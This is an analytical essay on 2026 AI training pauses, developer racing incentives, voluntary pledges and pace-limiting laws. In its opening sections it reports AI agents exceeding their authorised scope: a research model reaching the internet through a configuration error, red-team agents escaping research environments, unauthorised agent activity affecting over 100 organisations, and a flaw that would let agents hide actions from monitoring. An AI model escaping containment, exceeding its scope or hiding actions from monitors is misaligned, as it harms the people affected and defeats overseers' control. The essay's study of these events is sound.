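OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources towards safety as well. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to launch a new model soon and said the slowdown would affect only later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days after OpenAI announced the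 pause.

The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The 11-day pause exposed serious faults that the company had missed while working at full speed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its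 production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Reuters reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) (roughly, "New AIs are already too powerful to release"), OpenAI held the model back but released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later.

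Anthropic's November delay is different because no accident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company postponed pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety work and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued.

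No rival is known to have stopped in response to OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The companies had probably trained these models earlier, so the releases do not show that they sped up to take advantage of the pause.

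### Why a racing developer might stop alone

A developer can stop for selfish reasons and still be in a tragedy of the commons. In the five-developer example, an early release earns its developer 4, and each percentage point it adds to the chance of disaster gives that developer an expected loss of 2. Suppose that after a break-in, the developer concludes that its next release would add three points instead of one. Its expected loss would then be 6, more than the 4 it would earn, so it does better to wait, whatever the others do.

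The developer stops alone only if it thinks a release would add more than two points. But the five developers together lose 10 for each point added, so they would all be better off waiting if each release added more than 0.4 points. Between 0.4 and 2 points, all five release and all end up worse off than if they had waited. The pauses of 2026 are evidence that developers will stop when their own systems have frightened them, but they are not evidence about the more ordinary releases in this range, where a race would do harm.

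The pauses are evidence against the claim that racing benefits a company at every level of danger. They also weaken the argument that a careful company can never stop by itself without falling behind, since two companies stopped and both are still among the leaders.

### Concern, liability or good publicity?

OpenAI had a legal reason to stop as well as a moral one. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them that suffered losses might sue. A company that kept training despite a known weakness in its defences would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care. Fear of lawsuits or government action would have led to much the same pauses as concern for safety, so the dates of the pauses cannot show which motive was behind them.

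Fear of liability explains Anthropic's training delay less well, because no incident preceded it. But Anthropic would also suffer commercially if someone stole its model weights, so protecting them is partly in its own interest. Moving capabilities staff to alignment work is better evidence of concern for other people's safety.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the case for cynicism about Anthropic's training delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. Anthropic publicised the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and they rose about 7 percent that morning, though index funds also had to buy them that day. It had also released new versions of two models on 9 November.

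The same essay contains evidence on the other side. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares, that it had chosen to delay training by more than a month. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in that document could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real, even if outsiders cannot check its length.

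Yicai reports a different suspicion about OpenAI: online commenters thought a safety pause could become a convenient excuse for a disappointing training run. OpenAI's finances give some reason to doubt that it would pause lightly, since a company in its position would want to catch up with Anthropic. In the second quarter, OpenAI's revenue rose 18 percent to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss reached $12.3 billion, and Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion in revenue.

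The pauses may have been too short for anyone to lose a lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is nearly as long as the seven weeks a model typically spends in the lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both could be right, because Anthropic didn't stop the research that leads to more dangerous systems. That research may hardly slow even if the next Claude reaches customers six weeks late.

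Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is accurate, it is stronger evidence of restraint than any of the pauses in the table, though the only source is again the company itself.

On balance, the OpenAI pauses look like a developer protecting itself after its own systems failed, and Anthropic's delay looks like genuine caution that required little sacrifice. Nobody has yet shown that a developer will give up a long lead on its own when nothing has gone wrong.

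### When can developers cooperate without enforcement?

Askell and colleagues name five factors that help companies cooperate, which for them means developing responsibly in the expectation that others will too:

- High trust: developers expect one another to cooperate.
- Shared upside: everyone gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
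- Low advantage: a company that exploits others' cooperation does not gain much.
- Shared downside: everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the factors combine. If two developers are both careful, each gains 6. If both are careless, each loses 5. If only one is careful, it loses 8 and the careless one gains 4. A developer that thinks its rival will be careful with probability t should be careful itself if 6t − 8(1 − t) is greater than 4t − 5(1 − t), which is true when t is above 60 percent.

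| Change to the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| A developer that is careful alone loses 6 instead of 8 | 33% |
| Developers that are both careless lose 7 instead of 5 | 33% |
| A developer that is careless alone gains 7 instead of 4 | No amount is enough |

Carelessness is the dominant strategy in the last row, so a pledge can help only in the other three. Policy can also change exposure directly. For instance, governments could promise large contracts to developers that test for longer.

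Askell and colleagues are less sure than many later writers that being first brings a large advantage. They note that companies which enter a market late can copy the leader's research and often do better. They add that AI development may have no finish line, in which case developers would keep racing just to stay ahead, especially when the gaps between them were small. An open-ended race describes 2026 better than a sprint to a single invention does.

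Askell and colleagues propose correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more development to oversight, and rewarding companies for meeting safety standards. Correcting misconceptions matters because beliefs can make a race worse. They assume for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit, but warn that treating companies this way can make it true.

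*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2022) examines when voluntary ethical guidelines can succeed without enforcement. In its model, as in Han and colleagues' model of the race, people tend to copy behaviour that has worked well for others, though with some randomness. Following the guidelines requires a sacrifice, but if too few people follow them, everybody risks a loss. LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation is most likely when groups are small, the sacrifice is minor and people think failure is very risky.

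A simple calculation shows why small groups help. Suppose at least two-thirds of a group must comply to avoid an expected loss of 10 for each member, and every other member is equally likely to comply or not. In a group of three, a developer's choice decides the outcome when exactly one of the other two complies. This happens 50 percent of the time, so complying reduces the developer's expected loss by 5. In a group of nine, exactly five of the other eight must comply for its choice to matter. This happens 22 percent of the time, so the reduction is only 2.2. If complying itself means a loss of 3, the developer gains by complying in the group of three but not in the group of nine.

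This favours agreements among a few leading developers over declarations with dozens of signatories. It also favours commitments that require little of developers, which may explain the promises they have made.

### The evaluator pledge and the White House accord

In September, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, and within hours Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The promise was easy to match because it did little to slow development. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

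It could still make later agreements easier if it reassured each company that the other had no secret lead, which is the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This would work only if the evaluators reported enough to rivals or to a regulator, and companies have commercial reasons to limit what outsiders learn.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits, and sets no limit on speed.

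Gan's model of three developers suggests how much a promise to slow down could achieve if only one company kept it. The table shows the model's results when one developer cuts the share of its computing power that it uses to make systems more capable.

| The restrained developer's share | Its rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance of catastrophe if all do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
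| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One developer that almost stops its capability research achieves 27 percent of the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from its own systems. If its rivals had not slowed at all, the chance would still have fallen to about 61 percent, so their slowing accounts for only the last four percentage points of the drop.

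When one developer holds back, its rivals' chances of winning the prize for leadership rise, which may even lead them to speed up. If that prize makes up most of what a rival hopes to gain, improving its odds further is worth proportionately less to it, and it slows down. If the rival has a lot to gain even without winning, its better odds can make extra speed more attractive. With three developers, a small amount of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins. With five developers, the prize has to be more than 15 times that amount.

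A voluntary pledge by all three developers to keep to the slowest pace would not hold in this model either. At that pace, the benefit of another month of delay is far below a racing developer's hurdle, so each would gain by breaking the pledge.

Audits reduce the danger without slowing the race. If the accord led every developer to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the developers would respond by raising the share for capability from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety research and a common limit on speed, it would be about 4 percent.

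That result is probably too pessimistic about audits. Gan models them as more or better safety research and leaves out what monitoring itself might prevent. An auditor could have caught some of OpenAI's failures in July, such as tests that nobody was monitoring. Finding them would have been useful however fast OpenAI was moving, but it would not have given OpenAI a reason to slow down.

Competition law is an obstacle to going further. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that this could raise antitrust concerns. American officials weigh the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, which may leave room for safety standards. An agreement to delay new products is riskier, because it stops customers from buying something they otherwise could. Companies can avoid most of this problem if a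 legislature sets the limit.

### Laws that bind every developer

The European Union has had the strongest powers since August 2026, when the European Commission could start enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

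The largest fine, three percent of a year's turnover, is about 11 days' revenue. A developer that expected an early release to bring in more than that could decide the fine was worth paying. Losing the European market would be a much stronger deterrent. But these powers mainly concern models that developers put on that market, so they offer less protection against failures during internal use, and they do not limit the pace of development.

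Gan's argument about the accord also applies to Illinois's audit law. Making audits compulsory stops a careless company from refusing them, but each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up.

In November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would limit speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that such a law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. It would let the government block dangerous training runs as well as releases. It would also include his 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model helps to build the next. Lifland estimates how far waiting periods would push back two milestones if developers applied them to every improvement:

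| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They are much larger than the two or three days Lifland expects from Anthropic's training delay, because a waiting period slows each generation of models, while the postponement happens only once. He supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer, and he would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research.

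A waiting period is also hard to enforce. Anthropic's version exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what belongs in those categories. Exempt work is often hard to separate from other work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. A cap on computing power would be easier to check from outside, but a regulator would still need to know what each chip was being used for.

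OpenAI's leaders proposed a different limit on the same day as Amodei. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This would tie the pace of development to safety more directly than a fixed wait would. But somebody would have to decide what counts as proof, and the current science of testing provides little basis for deciding.

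David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because its fixed costs would be hardest on companies that make many small custom models. Lawmakers could exempt small models, but Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If the least careful developer determines the danger, as in Polborn's model, exempting that developer would remove much of the rule's benefit.

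By early December, the United States had no new law on the pace of AI development. The companies that say they want a common rule therefore still have to choose, as they did in September, between holding back alone and carrying on.

### China and the cost of waiting

An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of theirs. He has in mind an extra year or two of alignment work, so a purely domestic slowdown could use up the whole lead before that work was done.

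Amodei proposes to keep China behind by other means while America slows down. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Tighter chip controls could extend America's lead and so allow more caution at home, though they would also confirm the Chinese critics' suspicions.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead would last, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate, partly because the pause would help convince China that the offer was serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

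Whether that is wise depends on whether China would hold back once it trusted America to do the same. If it would, a pause that gave up some of America's lead might build that trust. If China would race anyway, six months of failed talks would use up between half and all of the lead. The two governments have at least agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a way to start finding out without giving up much.

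Amodei rejects a full stop partly because of what people would lose. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His proposed waiting period is a compromise. Customers could use a new model while its developer waited to use it for research, so patients would lose time only on later systems.

The size of that loss matters less than the size of the disaster the delay might prevent. Suppose later systems would save 100,000 lives a month and a rule delayed them by four months, so that 400,000 people died whom the systems would have saved. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, the rule is worth having if it lowers the chance by more than 0.005 percentage points. For an accident that would kill a million people, it has to lower the chance by more than 40 points. People who agree about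 how developers behave in a race can therefore disagree about whether to slow it down.
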